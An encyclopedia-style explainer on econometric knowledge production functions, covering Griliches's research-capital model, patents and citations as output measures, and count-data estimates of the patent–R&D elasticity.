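# Econometric knowledge production functions in the economics of research and development

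## What a knowledge production function is

A knowledge production function is an equation that relates what research produces to what goes into it. The inputs are usually spending on research and development or the number of researchers, and the outputs are usually patents or the productivity of the firms and countries that paid for the research. Economists have estimated such equations since the 1960s, first for farming and manufacturing, to find out how much of economic growth comes from research. Researchers have recently begun to fit similar equations to AI laboratories.

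The central difficulty is that economists cannot observe knowledge. They can find a company's laboratory spending in its accounts and count its patent applications, but they cannot measure what its engineers have learned. The equation therefore has to relate spending to patents through knowledge, an unobserved variable.

### The framework

The version behind most later work comes from the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, who developed it through his research on agriculture. In the 1950s he calculated what research on hybrid corn had been worth to the country. Heckman (2006) recounts in *Contributions of Zvi Griliches* that he soon came to doubt that anyone could generalise from case studies of successful innovations, and that in 1964 he turned to a statistical analysis of public research spending and farm productivity across American states. The statistical approach loses the detail of individual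 inventions, but it relates all measured productivity growth to all research spending, including spending on failures.

Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, laid out the general model. A firm produces its output with labour, physical capital and a stock of technical knowledge, K, known as research capital. Past research spending builds up that stock with a delay, and part of it goes out of date each year. He gave the relation the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the inputs multiply one another and each has a fixed exponent:

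$$Y = D\,C^{a}L^{b}K^{\gamma}e^{gt+u}$$

Y is output, C physical capital and L labour. D is a constant, g is a steady rate of improvement from other sources, t is time, and u collects everything that nobody measured. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is much easier to estimate:

$$\log Y = \log D + gt + a\log C + b\log L + \gamma\log K + u$$

The parameter of interest is γ, the research capital elasticity. It is the percentage by which output rises when research capital rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

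Many studies use an equivalent version in terms of total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined index of labour and physical capital. It represents the part of output that those measured inputs do not explain. If doubling both inputs would double output, productivity growth in the model equals g plus γ times the growth rate of research capital.

Patents came in later. In 1979 Griliches set them aside in a footnote, because patent counts covered only a limited range of industries. Once the US Patent Office had computerised its records, Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, added them to the picture. In their scheme research spending, together with a good deal of luck, produces new knowledge. The firm patents some of it, so patents are a noisy sign of the additions to the stock, and the knowledge also shows up in productivity and in the firm's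 stock-market value. They kept the name "knowledge production function" for the step from spending to new knowledge; Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, put it over the whole diagram. What they could actually estimate was an equation that skips the unobserved middle:

$$\log P_{it} = f_i + dt + w\log R_{it} + e_{it}$$

P is the number of patents that firm i applies for in year t, R is its research spending, f is a constant particular to each firm, d is a time trend and e is what remains. (Pakes and Griliches used spending in the current year and in each of the five years before; a single term stands for all six here.)

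The coefficient w is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to research spending multiplied by the elasticity of patenting with respect to new knowledge. A value of 0.5 could mean that research has sharply diminishing returns and firms patent in proportion to what they discover, or that discoveries grow in proportion to spending and firms patent a shrinking share of them. Pakes and Griliches pointed out that these explanations cannot be separated using the patent equation alone. Separating them requires another indicator of knowledge, such as productivity or market value.

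If research capital is a weighted sum of past budgets, the output equation assumes that doubling one year's budget doubles that year's addition to the stock, with no diminishing returns within the year. Griliches acknowledged this and mentioned an alternative in which new knowledge depends on both current spending and the existing stock, a form that economists studying whole economies later made central. In 1990 he wrote that thinking of knowledge as something with a production function was "a particularly American view", and that less neoclassical economists would deny that it was useful or that causes ran in only one direction.

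### Reading an elasticity

This example uses two imaginary firms in two successive years. Their labour and physical capital do not change, and a fifth of their research capital goes out of date each year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Research spending | Patents | Research capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, year 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Small firm, year 2 | 12 | 22 | 52 | 200.55 |
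| Large firm, year 1 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Large firm, year 2 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

Let the research capital elasticity be 0.07. One per cent more research capital then means 0.07 per cent more output. For the small firm in year 1, one per cent of research capital is $0.5 million and 0.07 per cent of output is $0.14 million, so each extra dollar of research capital brings in 28 cents of output a year. That is the rate of return, and the general rule is

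$$\rho = \gamma\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

or the elasticity times output divided by research capital: 0.07 × 200/50 = 0.28. An elasticity that looks negligible can go with a handsome return, simply because research capital is small next to output.

The value 0.07 comes from *Returns to Research and Development Expenditures in the Private Sector* (Griliches, 1980), a study of 883 large American manufacturers. Earlier estimates had clustered around 0.05 for public research in agriculture and 0.1 for private research in selected manufacturing industries. Looking back on the study in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) gave the overall elasticity as about 0.07 and the implied return as 27 per cent. He called the return "gross" because it makes no allowance for research going out of date, and "excess" because the ordinary labour and capital figures already count the researchers and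 their equipment, so the 27 per cent comes on top of a normal payment for them.

With the same elasticity, the large firm, which has only two dollars of output per dollar of research capital, earns a return of 14 per cent, half that of the small firm. An economist who assumes one elasticity for all firms therefore assumes different returns, and one who assumes a common return assumes different elasticities. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, consider a common rate of return the more sensible assumption in principle, but report that estimates made that way have proved less stable. They suggest this is because firms choose their research based on expected returns, while the data contain actual returns, which can vary enormously.

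All of this treats measured output as accurate, which is a mistake in research-heavy industries. Griliches gave the example of a new, faster photographic film that costs a dollar a roll to make, the same as the price of the old film. If the inventor licenses it freely, the price stays at a dollar, sales rise from 8,000 rolls to 10,000, costs rise in proportion, and measured productivity does not change. If a monopolist could charge every buyer the most that buyer would pay, measured productivity would rise about fiftyfold. The invention is the same in both cases, but official statistics mostly capture the part of the gain that the seller keeps. In defence, space and health, statisticians of the time measured output largely by its inputs, so improvements barely showed up in the figures. Griliches estimated that such areas accounted for about half of all reported research spending. Measured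 output can also overstate the benefits of research, because a firm's research may raise its sales by taking customers from a rival, which is a gain for the firm but only a transfer for the economy as a whole.

### Where the estimates come from

A regression is a procedure for choosing the coefficients of an equation so that its predictions are as close as possible to the observed values, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between them. The procedure is mechanical, and most of the debate in this field is about which comparisons to use it for.

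Researchers can estimate the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending by comparing firms with each other or by comparing each firm with itself over time. If a large firm spends ten times as much on research as a small one in year 1 and has ten times as many patents, the cross-section estimate is 1. If the small firm's spending then rises by 20 per cent and its patents by 10 per cent in year 2, while the large firm's spending and patents stay the same, the within-firm estimate is about 0.5. The large firm's unchanged patenting shows that there is no general trend to explain the small firm's increase. The within-firm comparison requires panel data, meaning observations of the same firms over several years.

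Both figures describe the table correctly. They differ because the large firm may have an advantage the small one lacks, such as better scientists or lawyers who patent more readily, and a cross-section estimate includes the effect of that advantage in the effect of research spending. The within-firm estimate removes it because a firm's permanent characteristics are part of its constant, f, which drops out.

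Griliches (1984) summarised early results from real panels in *Introduction to "R & D, Patents, and Productivity"*. Firms that spend more on research receive more patents, and a firm's patenting tends to change when its research spending does. The second relationship is far weaker: research spending typically accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in patenting between firms and about 30 per cent of the variation over time within them, according to his 1990 survey.

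The within-firm comparison is cleaner but has much less variation to use, and this is a bigger problem for output than for patents. The small firm's extra research capital raised its output by about a quarter of one per cent. An ordinary swing in sales of two or three per cent would hide that effect, which is why these studies need hundreds of firms. Differences over time are also more vulnerable to errors in the measured inputs. To avoid relying on one comparison, Griliches estimated the equation twice in his study of the 883 manufacturers, once on the levels of 1963 and once on growth rates over 1957–65. Using growth rates cancels permanent differences in efficiency between firms, but it also removes most of the variation in the data.

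The choice of comparison raises the question of identification, which is about what variation in the data determines the coefficient and whether something else could have produced the same pattern. The large firm in the table has more research capital than the small one, but presumably it also has more workers and more machines, so comparing the two firms cannot show which of the three accounts for its larger output. More data of the same sort do not always help. Griliches considered the effect of NASA's research on the American economy. NASA's spending had risen until the mid-1960s and then fallen for a decade. Because any benefit would come after long and variable delays, he reckoned that this history amounted to at most two observations, one of rising spending and one of falling spending.

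Firms also set their research budgets with their prospects in mind. If the small firm spent more in year 2 because it already expected a good market, then its prospects raised both its research and its output, and even a within-firm estimate overstates the effect of research. The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts research spending but affects output only through that spending. A research tax credit would work as an instrument if the small firm's state introduced one for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects and the large firm's state did not introduce one. The economist would then use only the part of the change in spending that the credit caused. Good instruments are scarce, however. The textbook candidate in 1979 was the price of research inputs, but Griliches noted that no such price series existed for individual industries, and that any series one built would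 move closely with the general cost of labour and capital.

### Measuring a return and predicting one

Economists use these estimates to measure what past research yielded and to predict what more research would yield, two uses that are easy to confuse.

The 1979 framework suits the first purpose. Griliches wrote that, given good data, it can estimate average returns to past research and give some indication of whether they are changing, but it cannot show whether a particular proposed project is a good bet. Measuring a past return is hard because it requires separating the effect of research from the effects of everything that moved with it. Prediction also requires the relationship to hold in the future. Hall and colleagues see no reason for estimates to be stable across periods, industries or countries, because the return depends on the firm's strategy, its competitors' strategies and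 the state of the economy, much of which nobody can foresee when the firm sets its budget.

A forecaster must also decide which other inputs will change. The elasticity measures the effect of more research with labour and physical capital held fixed, but successful research usually leads a firm to build plant and train staff. Someone planning a budget will often want the total effect, including those investments.

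A forecast of what a large increase in research capital would bring also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the small firm in the table considers raising its research capital from $50 million to $500 million. Output rises by about $35 million if the elasticity stays at 0.07, but by $126 million if the rate of return stays at 28 per cent. Both assumptions start from the same estimate, and for the change that actually occurred, from $50 million to $52 million, their predictions differ by about $10,000 on an output of $200 million. No regression on ordinary company data could detect a difference that small. Griliches made the same point about functional form in general, and he did not think the choice mattered greatly for measuring past returns.

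## Patents and citations as measures of research output

Many knowledge production functions use patents to measure output because no other record of invention covers so many technologies, countries and years. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited period, now 20 years from the application in the United States. The inventor must show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled practitioner. The published document names the inventor and the owner, describes the invention and cites the earlier patents it builds on. The legal purpose of these citations is to identify what already existed, which the new patent cannot claim. Applicants must disclose the earlier work they know of, but a patent examiner settles the final list, so a citation does not always mean that the inventor learned anything from the older patent.

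Much research never leads to a patent. Some inventions do not qualify, and firms keep others secret or rely on getting to market first. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, found that 19 per cent of the listed American manufacturers with accumulated research spending had no patents at all. They also noted that there are no systematic data on unpatented inventions, so nobody knows how representative the patented ones are. Their representativeness surely differs between industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in work that Griliches reported in 1984, found that firms outside the drug industry would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented innovations without any patent protection.

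Patents also vary widely in value. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg examined about a million patents and found that a quarter had no citations and four had more than 200. They fitted the citation counts to a Pareto distribution, a standard description of very unequal quantities, and estimated its exponent at 1.8. A Pareto distribution with an exponent between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so a single exceptional patent can shift the average of a very large portfolio. The citations did not follow the Pareto curve exactly, but two firms with a thousand patents each may still have produced very different amounts of useful knowledge.

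### Counting patents on CT scanners

Testing whether citations could correct for these differences required a measure of the value of inventions that did not come from patents. Trajtenberg's *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990) had such a measure for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the inside of the body. The British firm EMI developed the scanners in the early 1970s, and about twenty competitors soon followed.

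The value estimates came from his earlier study, *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations* (1989). He collected the prices and technical attributes of every scanner marketed in the United States from 1973 to 1982, together with more than 2,000 sales to hospitals. From the hospitals' choices he estimated how much they would pay for improvements such as a faster scan or a sharper image. He could then calculate what a typical hospital gained from choosing among this year's scanners instead of last year's:

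$$W_t=\frac{1}{\lambda_t}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m_t}e^{\phi(z_{it},p_{it})},\qquad \Delta W_t=W_t-W_{t-1}$$

Here m is the number of scanners on sale, φ is the benefit to a hospital of a scanner with attributes z and price p, and λ is the benefit of an extra dollar, which converts the result into money. The sum rises when a new scanner goes on sale or an existing one becomes better or cheaper. He calculated each year's total gain by multiplying the gain per hospital, ΔW, by the number of hospitals that would benefit in that year and later. He left out manufacturers' profits because they were roughly zero across the industry.

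The gains came mostly in the early years. In 1982 dollars, the 1974 improvements were worth $8.7 million to a typical hospital and $6.9 billion in total, while the 1978 improvements were worth $0.12 million and $79 million.

On the patent side, he retrieved every American CT patent up to the end of 1986, 456 in all, and dated each by its application. His weighted count gives each patent one point for itself and one for each later CT patent that cites it:

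$$WPC_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}(1+C_i)$$

EMI's first patent, with 72 citations, therefore counts as 73, and a patent with no citations counts as 1. The following shares, calculated from his annual figures, show how much of each total up to 1982 had accumulated by the end of 1976.

| Measure | Share accumulated by the end of 1976 |
|---|---|
| Estimated value of innovations | 92% |
| Citation-weighted patents | 60% |
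| Research spending | 38% |
| Simple patent count | 32% |

Simple patent counts follow research spending, and they peaked in 1977, when most of the valuable improvements had already reached hospitals. Weighting patents by citations shifts the count towards the earlier years when those improvements appeared, but not far enough to match their timing.

The correlations show the same pattern. For patents held by scanner manufacturers, with a three-month lag, the weighted count had a correlation of 0.69 with the gain per hospital and 0.76 with the total gain. The simple count had correlations of −0.08 and 0.13. However, the simple count of all CT patents had a correlation of 0.93 with research spending five months earlier. Trajtenberg compared patents to economists' working papers, which a department produces roughly in proportion to its staff and whose number is a far better indicator of effort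 than of contribution.

He then tried raising each patent's citations to a power, so that the tenth citation could count for more than the first. An exponent of 1.3 gave the best correlation with the gain per hospital, 0.81. This suggests that a patent's value rises more than proportionally with its citations, but he chose the exponent to fit the same ten annual observations he used to calculate the correlation. Ten observations from one technology are also weak evidence for the main result, as he acknowledged. He could not easily have tested it more widely, because there were hardly any independent estimates of the value of inventions.

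A survey offers some support from outside medicine. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions*, obtained estimates from patent owners of the value of 964 inventions whose German patents had stayed in force for the full term. The more valuable inventions tended to have more citations. Patents renewed to full term also had significantly more citations than those allowed to lapse.

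### Why semiconductor patents multiplied

Patent counts are also hard to compare over time because firms can change how much of their research they patent, as American semiconductor companies did in the 1980s. In surveys in 1983 and 1994, their research managers ranked patents among the least effective ways of profiting from an invention, behind lead time, secrecy and skill in manufacturing or design. Yet Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, found that the industry's patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. The ratio for manufacturing as a whole barely changed.

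Their explanation begins in 1982, when Congress created a specialised appeals court that made patents easier to defend. In 1986 Polaroid won a patent case against Kodak that led to damages of almost $1 billion and a court order that forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business. Texas Instruments was meanwhile enforcing its chip patents and raising its royalties. A chip may use hundreds of technologies that other companies may have patented. By the mid-1990s a new factory cost more than $1 billion and had a useful life of little more than five years, so a court order to stop production would have been ruinous. Manufacturers therefore built up their own patents to trade in licensing negotiations. In some of these negotiations, the parties simply counted patents.

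In interviews at seven firms, managers described "harvesting" inventions that their engineers had already made but that nobody had previously thought worth the cost of patenting. One manufacturer with a fairly stable research budget had raised its patent applications from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996.

Hall and Ziedonis analysed 95 firms over 1979–1995, relating each firm's patents to its research spending, size and other characteristics, with a separate constant for each year. The constants, which measure the change in patenting that these characteristics do not explain, rose by about 10 per cent a year after 1986 and had roughly doubled by 1995, so the arrival of new kinds of firm did not account for the surge. Among 34 established firms, those with more plant and equipment per worker patented no more than others in 1979–83. By 1989–93, firms with one per cent more plant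 and equipment per worker had 0.57 per cent more patents, as would be expected if owners of expensive factories were patenting to protect themselves.

The increase in chip patents might instead reflect more productive research, which is how Kortum and Lerner (1998) explained the rise in American patenting across all industries. If chip companies were patenting inventions they would once have ignored, the average quality of their patents should have fallen, but the evidence on this is weak. Citations per semiconductor patent fell from 1.5 to 1.4 times the manufacturing average during the 1980s, but citations from other firms rose, perhaps because the threat of lawsuits led firms to cite more defensively. The number of legal claims per patent showed no clear decline. The interviews and the new importance of factories make a strong case that much of the increase came from strategy, but they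 do not rule out some improvement in research.

Pakes and Griliches had identified this ambiguity in the patent equation. An economist who assumed that firms always patented the same share of their discoveries would have concluded that semiconductor research became twice as productive in ten years.

### Correcting for citations still to come

Patents are cited for decades, so citation counts for recent patents are incomplete, a problem economists call truncation. Patent counts are also truncated, but less severely, because the patent office takes only about two years to grant an application. With data ending in 1995, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg multiplied the count of successful applications from 1994 by 1.166 to allow for grants still to come.

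For citations, they estimated how a typical patent's citations are spread over the 30 years after its grant. They then divided each patent's observed citations by the share of its 30-year total that a typical patent would have received by the same age. Suppose that share is 20 per cent after three years and 60 per cent after eleven, and the data end in 1996. Three imaginary patents would then be adjusted as follows.

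| Patent | Granted | Citations by 1996 | Share expected by then | Estimated lifetime citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1985 | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| B | 1993 | 5 | 20% | 25 |
| C | 1993 | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The correction reverses the order of A and B. It also magnifies the effect of chance, because one more early citation would raise the estimate for B by five. The estimate for C stays at zero, although some patents with no citations after three years will receive them later. The three economists therefore ended their main sample in 1992 and also ran their analysis on 1979–1988 alone.

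The method assumes that citations arrive on the same schedule in every period and for both important and unimportant patents. It also does not correct for the rise in the number of earlier patents that the average patent cites, which makes each citation less significant. *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, which introduced the public dataset used in much of this work, proposed dividing a patent's citations by the average for its group, such as patents from the same field and year. This removes differences in citation habits, but it also removes any real difference in quality between one year's inventions and another's. As an alternative, the paper proposed estimating the separate influences on citation rates statistically.

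Lerner and Seru (2022), in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data*, warned that the usual corrections can fail when researchers add up patents by firm. The mix of firms and technologies that produce patants has changed over time, and truncation affects some more than others, so the remaining errors are related to firm characteristics. For example, if young companies cluster in a field where citations arrive late, a study whose data end too soon could wrongly conclude that youth makes firms less inventive. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

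### What investors pay for

The stock market provides a test of citations on a much larger scale than CT scanners. Investors price a company on the profits they expect, so if citations indicate valuable knowledge, firms with heavily cited patents should be worth more than their physical assets suggest. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg matched more than half a million patents to American companies and studied 4,864 listed manufacturers between 1976 and 1995. Their measure of success was Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets:

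$$\log Q_{it}=\log q_t+\log\!\left(1+\gamma_1\frac{R\&D_{it}}{A_{it}}+\gamma_2\frac{PAT_{it}}{R\&D_{it}}+\gamma_3\frac{CITES_{it}}{PAT_{it}}\right)+\varepsilon_{it}$$

R&D, PAT and CITES are accumulated stocks of research spending, patents and citations. A is physical assets, and q with a time subscript is the average for the year. The ratios separate how much research a firm has done, how many patents it got from that research and how many citations those patents received.

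The stocks of research spending, patents and citations were all related to firms' market value. One extra citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3 per cent higher, and the relation was steepest for firms with the most citations per patent. Firms with two to three times the median number of citations per patent had a market value premium of 35 per cent, and those with 20 or more had a premium of 54 per cent. Of the three stocks used one at a time, research spending explained market value best, followed by citations and then patent counts.

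The premium in a given year was associated mainly with citations that patents received later, especially those that could not have been predicted from earlier citations. Investors evidently knew something about the inventions before the citations appeared. This suggests that citations do reflect the value of inventions, but it makes them less useful for judging recent research.

These estimates come largely from differences between firms, because the model by design has no separate constant for each firm. Good management, which can lead to both better patents and a higher share price, may therefore account for part of the 3 per cent.

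Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) used share prices to value individual patents in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*. They matched 1.9 million American patents issued between 1926 and 2010 to listed companies and examined how each company's share price moved in the days after the patent office announced a grant. Trading increased after these announcements and prices moved more than on other days, which suggests that the announcements gave investors new information.

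A patent's effect on its owner's share price is hard to measure because it is small compared with ordinary price movements. If a company is worth $10 billion and its shares commonly move by one per cent in a day, its value commonly changes by $100 million in a day, while a good patent might be worth $5 million. Estimates of how much of each price movement came from the patent therefore rely on assumptions about the statistical distributions of patent values and of unrelated news. The results reportedly do not depend much on which distributions are chosen. Even so, these model-based estimates are more reliable for large groups of patents than for single patents.

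An additional citation was associated with a patent value 0.1 to 3.2 per cent higher, depending on the specification. When a firm's innovation, measured by the new values, rose by one standard deviation, the firm grew 2.5 to 4.6 per cent more over five years. When its competitors' innovation rose by as much and its own did not, it grew 2.7 to 5.1 per cent less. With citation-weighted patent counts, the relationship between a firm's own innovation and its growth was somewhat weaker, and competitors' innovation was not associated with a comparable reduction in growth.

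Kogan and colleagues conclude that their measure is the better guide to private value, meaning the profits a patent brings its owner. A patent on a trivial improvement can be very profitable if it keeps rivals out, so private value may be a poor indicator of scientific importance or benefit to society.

Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, applied these estimates to the discovery of high-temperature superconductors by two IBM researchers in 1986. Sixteen IBM patents cited the original paper and had an estimated value of $146 million. Another 563 cited outside research that had built on it, and the patents related to that research were worth an estimated $1.9 billion. These sums do not show how much less IBM would have earned without the discovery. Across listed American firms from 1990 to 2012, a firm's own patents directly cited only 7 per cent of its scientific publications, so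 a patent count can easily miss what a corporate laboratory contributes through published science.

### Comparing the words of patents

A newer approach uses the text of patents instead of citations or share prices. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy, 2021) compares the wording of American patents from 1840 onwards, giving more weight to terms that were rare when the patent appeared. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, on the reasoning that it introduced something new that others then took up.

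The method can be used for periods when patents did not systematically include citations, and it covers inventors outside publicly traded firms. But an invention's influence on later patents still takes years to appear, so the measure remains truncated for recent patents. Changes in how lawyers draft patents could also be mistaken for changes in technology, and the method still omits unpatented research.

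### Matching the measure to the question

Simple patent counts can be used to compare research activity among firms in one industry over a period when patent law and firms' patenting habits were stable. They are a poor basis for claiming that research has become more or less productive, unless other evidence shows that firms patented the same share of their inventions throughout. International comparisons should account for which office granted the patents. In *The Market Value of Patents and R&D*, a study of European firms from 1991 to 2004, Hall, Thoma and Torrisi found that investors appeared to value only patents granted in the United States, with or without a European one.

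Citation weights are useful for studying which inventions mattered within a field, provided enough years have passed for citations to accumulate. Estimates from share prices are better for studying what a listed firm earned from its inventions or took from its rivals, and because they are in dollars, they allow comparisons across industries and decades. Text similarity is most useful for studying long periods. Measuring the benefit of research to society requires something closer to the hospital data, with records of prices, product attributes and buyers' choices that few industries have.

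## How many patents research spending yields

Among large American manufacturers in the 1970s, a company with twice the research budget of another had roughly twice as many patents, but a company that doubled its own budget could expect its patents to rise by only a quarter to a half. The difference matters to a firm planning a large expansion of research. With a tenfold increase in research spending, an elasticity of 1 would bring ten times as many patents, while an elasticity of 0.3 would only double them.

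### The first panel

Pakes and Griliches followed 121 manufacturers from 1968 to 1975. Few American companies published their research spending before 1972, so they relied on firms that had done so in the 1960s. Drug and chemical firms were overrepresented in this group. They left out firms that spent less than $500,000 on research in any year, because patenting followed a different pattern in small research departments. The remaining firms spent an average of about $27 million a year on research, adjusted for inflation, and filed about 70 successful patent applications.

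The six coefficients on current and past research spending in their patent equation added up to 0.61, with a standard error of 0.08. A standard error measures the likely size of chance errors in an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. A firm that permanently raised its research spending by 10 per cent could therefore expect about 6 per cent more patents after five years.

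For a given amount of research, firms applied for about 4 per cent fewer patents each year. The trend was negative in every industry except drugs. Research may have become less productive, or firms may have patented a smaller share of their inventions.

These results rest on very little variation. Changes over time within firms made up only 4 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of research spending and 7 per cent of that in the logarithm of patents. The rest was differences between firms, which the firm constants remove.

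### Models for small counts

A firm with no patents in a year cannot be entered directly in an equation in logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. This hardly affected Pakes and Griliches, since only 3 per cent of their observations were zeros. They added a separate term for those observations, which in effect replaced each zero with a number between 0.1 and 0.7. In a sample with many small firms, the choice of that number can determine the result. If a firm raises its research spending by half and goes from no patents to one, the implied elasticity is 0.9 with the zero counted as 0.7, and 5.7 with it counted as 0.1. Dropping the zeros would be no better, because the sample would then include small firms only in years when they were lucky enough to get a patent.

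The logarithmic equation also treats a rise from one patent to two like a rise from 100 to 200, although the first is much more likely to happen by chance. Hausman, Hall and Griliches avoided both problems in *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship* (1984) by modelling the patent counts directly. They used data on 128 firms for 1968–74, taken from the set that Pakes and Griliches had analysed.

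Their starting point was the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a given average rate. In the simplest version, the probability that firm i applies for n patents in year t is

$$\Pr(P_{it}=n)=\frac{e^{-\mu_{it}}\mu_{it}^{\,n}}{n!},\qquad \mu_{it}=\exp(a+dt+w\log R_{it})$$

Here μ is the expected number of patents, a is a constant, d is the time trend and R is research spending. The exponential keeps μ above zero and makes w the elasticity of μ with respect to R. The model can handle actual counts of zero because it takes the logarithm of μ, not of the count itself. For example, a firm with an expected count of half a patent a year has a 61 per cent chance of none, a 30 per cent chance of one and a 9 per cent chance of more.

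A fixed-effects version gives each firm its own constant, f, in place of a. Hausman and colleagues removed these constants by taking each firm's total patents over the whole period as given and asking only how they were spread over the years. The expected share in year t is

$$\frac{e^{dt}R_{it}^{\,w}}{\sum_s e^{ds}R_{is}^{\,w}}$$

The firm's constant multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it cancels. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on research in one year and $20 million in the next, applies for 30 patents over the two years, and there is no trend. The expected counts are 10 patents and then 20 if the elasticity is 1, and 15 in each year if it is 0. If the firm applied for 12 and then 18, the best estimate is 0.58, because doubling its research raised its patents by half. A firm with no patents in any year doesn't affect the estimate, because it has no patents to divide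 between the years.

The method also avoids a bias that affects some other models. When researchers estimate a separate constant for each firm from only a few years of data, errors in the constants can bias the other coefficients. According to the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, this bias can be severe in logistic models, which predict yes-or-no outcomes, but does not arise in Poisson models.

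A more practical weakness of the Poisson distribution is that its variance must equal its mean. A firm that expects 100 patents a year should then have between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20, but real patent counts usually vary more. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Ignoring it makes the standard errors too small, so the estimates look more precise than they are.

The negative binomial model allows for the additional variation by letting the expected number of patents itself fluctuate at random. In a common version, the variance is

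$$\operatorname{Var}(P_{it})=\mu_{it}+\kappa\mu_{it}^2$$

where κ measures the extra randomness and a value of zero brings back the Poisson model. With κ at 0.04, the firm that expects 100 patents has a standard deviation of 22 instead of 10. Combining this model with firm effects is awkward, however. The econometrician Greene pointed out that in the 1984 random-effects version, which treats differences between firms as random draws, those differences do not enter the expected count in the way one would naturally assume.

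Hausman and colleagues needed two kinds of extra randomness to fit the data, one for differences between firms and another, with a different variance, for changes within them. They also confirmed that firms were getting fewer patents from their more recent research. But better treatment of the counts did not make the within-firm elasticity much larger. Hall, Griliches and Hausman examined changes over time most extensively in a third study, published in 1986. Griliches drew on all three studies in his 1990 survey and put the total elasticity within firms between 0.3 and 0.6. He noted that different estimation methods and ways of weighting the firms gave similar estimates.

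### The gap between the two elasticities

The best source for comparisons between firms was a larger dataset covering about 2,600 American manufacturers, described in *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (Bound, Cummins and colleagues, 1982). The table compares the elasticities Griliches reported from the dataset's 1976 figures with the range he gave for changes within firms. The last column converts each elasticity into the increase in patents associated with doubling research spending.

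| Comparison | Elasticity | Additional patents with twice the research |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms spending less than $2 million | 0.44 | 36% |
| Between firms spending more than $2 million | 1.04 | 106% |
| The same larger firms, with zeros treated separately | 0.8 | 74% |
| Within firms over time | 0.3–0.6 | 23–52% |

Most firms in the first panel had large research programmes, so the relevant gap is between the last row and the two above it. The low figure for small firms is hard to interpret because few small manufacturers are listed on a stock market, and those that are tend to be unusually successful.

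The cross-section estimates depend heavily on the method. When Bound and colleagues fitted four models to the same firms, the Poisson model and nonlinear least squares gave elasticities below 1, while ordinary least squares and the negative binomial model gave elasticities above 1. According to Griliches, the estimates differ because the methods give different weight to small and large firms and treat zeros differently. The within-firm estimates are lower than the cross-section estimates under every method, so the statistical treatment of counts cannot explain the whole gap between them.

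One explanation is that the cross-section estimate is too high because some firms have lasting advantages, such as better scientists, that raise their patent counts and also give them reason to spend more on research. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and the cross-section estimate is 0.9. A firm with ten times the research spending of another would then have about eight times as many patents. Its larger budget would account for a factor of 3.2, and the lasting advantages that go with large budgets for the remaining factor of 2.5.

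Hausman and colleagues found some direct evidence of such advantages, as firms with high research intensity also tended to patent more readily. Most of that relationship disappeared once they controlled for each firm's book value and whether it belonged to a science-based industry. This test is imperfect because research spending rises almost in proportion to firm size, so adjusting for size can also remove part of the effect of research itself.

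Pakes and Griliches tested the hypothesis that the firm constants were unrelated to research spending and rejected it. This fits the first explanation but does not establish it, because the constants include any difference between firms that the within-firm elasticity does not explain. If that elasticity were too low for some other reason, the constants would appear to rise with research spending even if large spenders had no advantage.

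Griliches suggested that the estimated coefficient may be too low because research and development spending, even when correctly reported, is an inaccurate measure of the research that leads to patents. Most of the money goes on development, but firms usually apply for patents early in a project. A company's budget may therefore jump because an existing project has reached an expensive stage, with no new inventions to patent. Random error of this kind shrinks the coefficient towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

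Attenuation can be severe in estimates within firms even when it is negligible in comparisons between them. In the panel of 121 firms, the logarithm of research spending had a variance of 1.72, of which changes within firms made up about 0.07. If irrelevant swings in development spending, typically about 17 per cent of the budget, contributed 0.03, they would account for less than 2 per cent of the total variance but more than 40 per cent of the variance within firms. A true elasticity of 1 would then appear as 0.98 in a comparison between firms and as 0.56 within them. The size of the swings is hypothetical, but the example shows that ordinary fluctuations could produce the whole gap between the two kinds of estimate.

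If this explanation is right, research and patents should be most closely correlated in industries where research budgets changed most. The evidence from the first panel is mixed. Research budgets varied far more over time at the ten computer and office-machine companies than at most others, and research spending accounted for about half of the variation in their patents over time. But it accounted for nearly as much at eight electronics companies whose budgets changed little. With so few firms in each industry, neither result is strong evidence.

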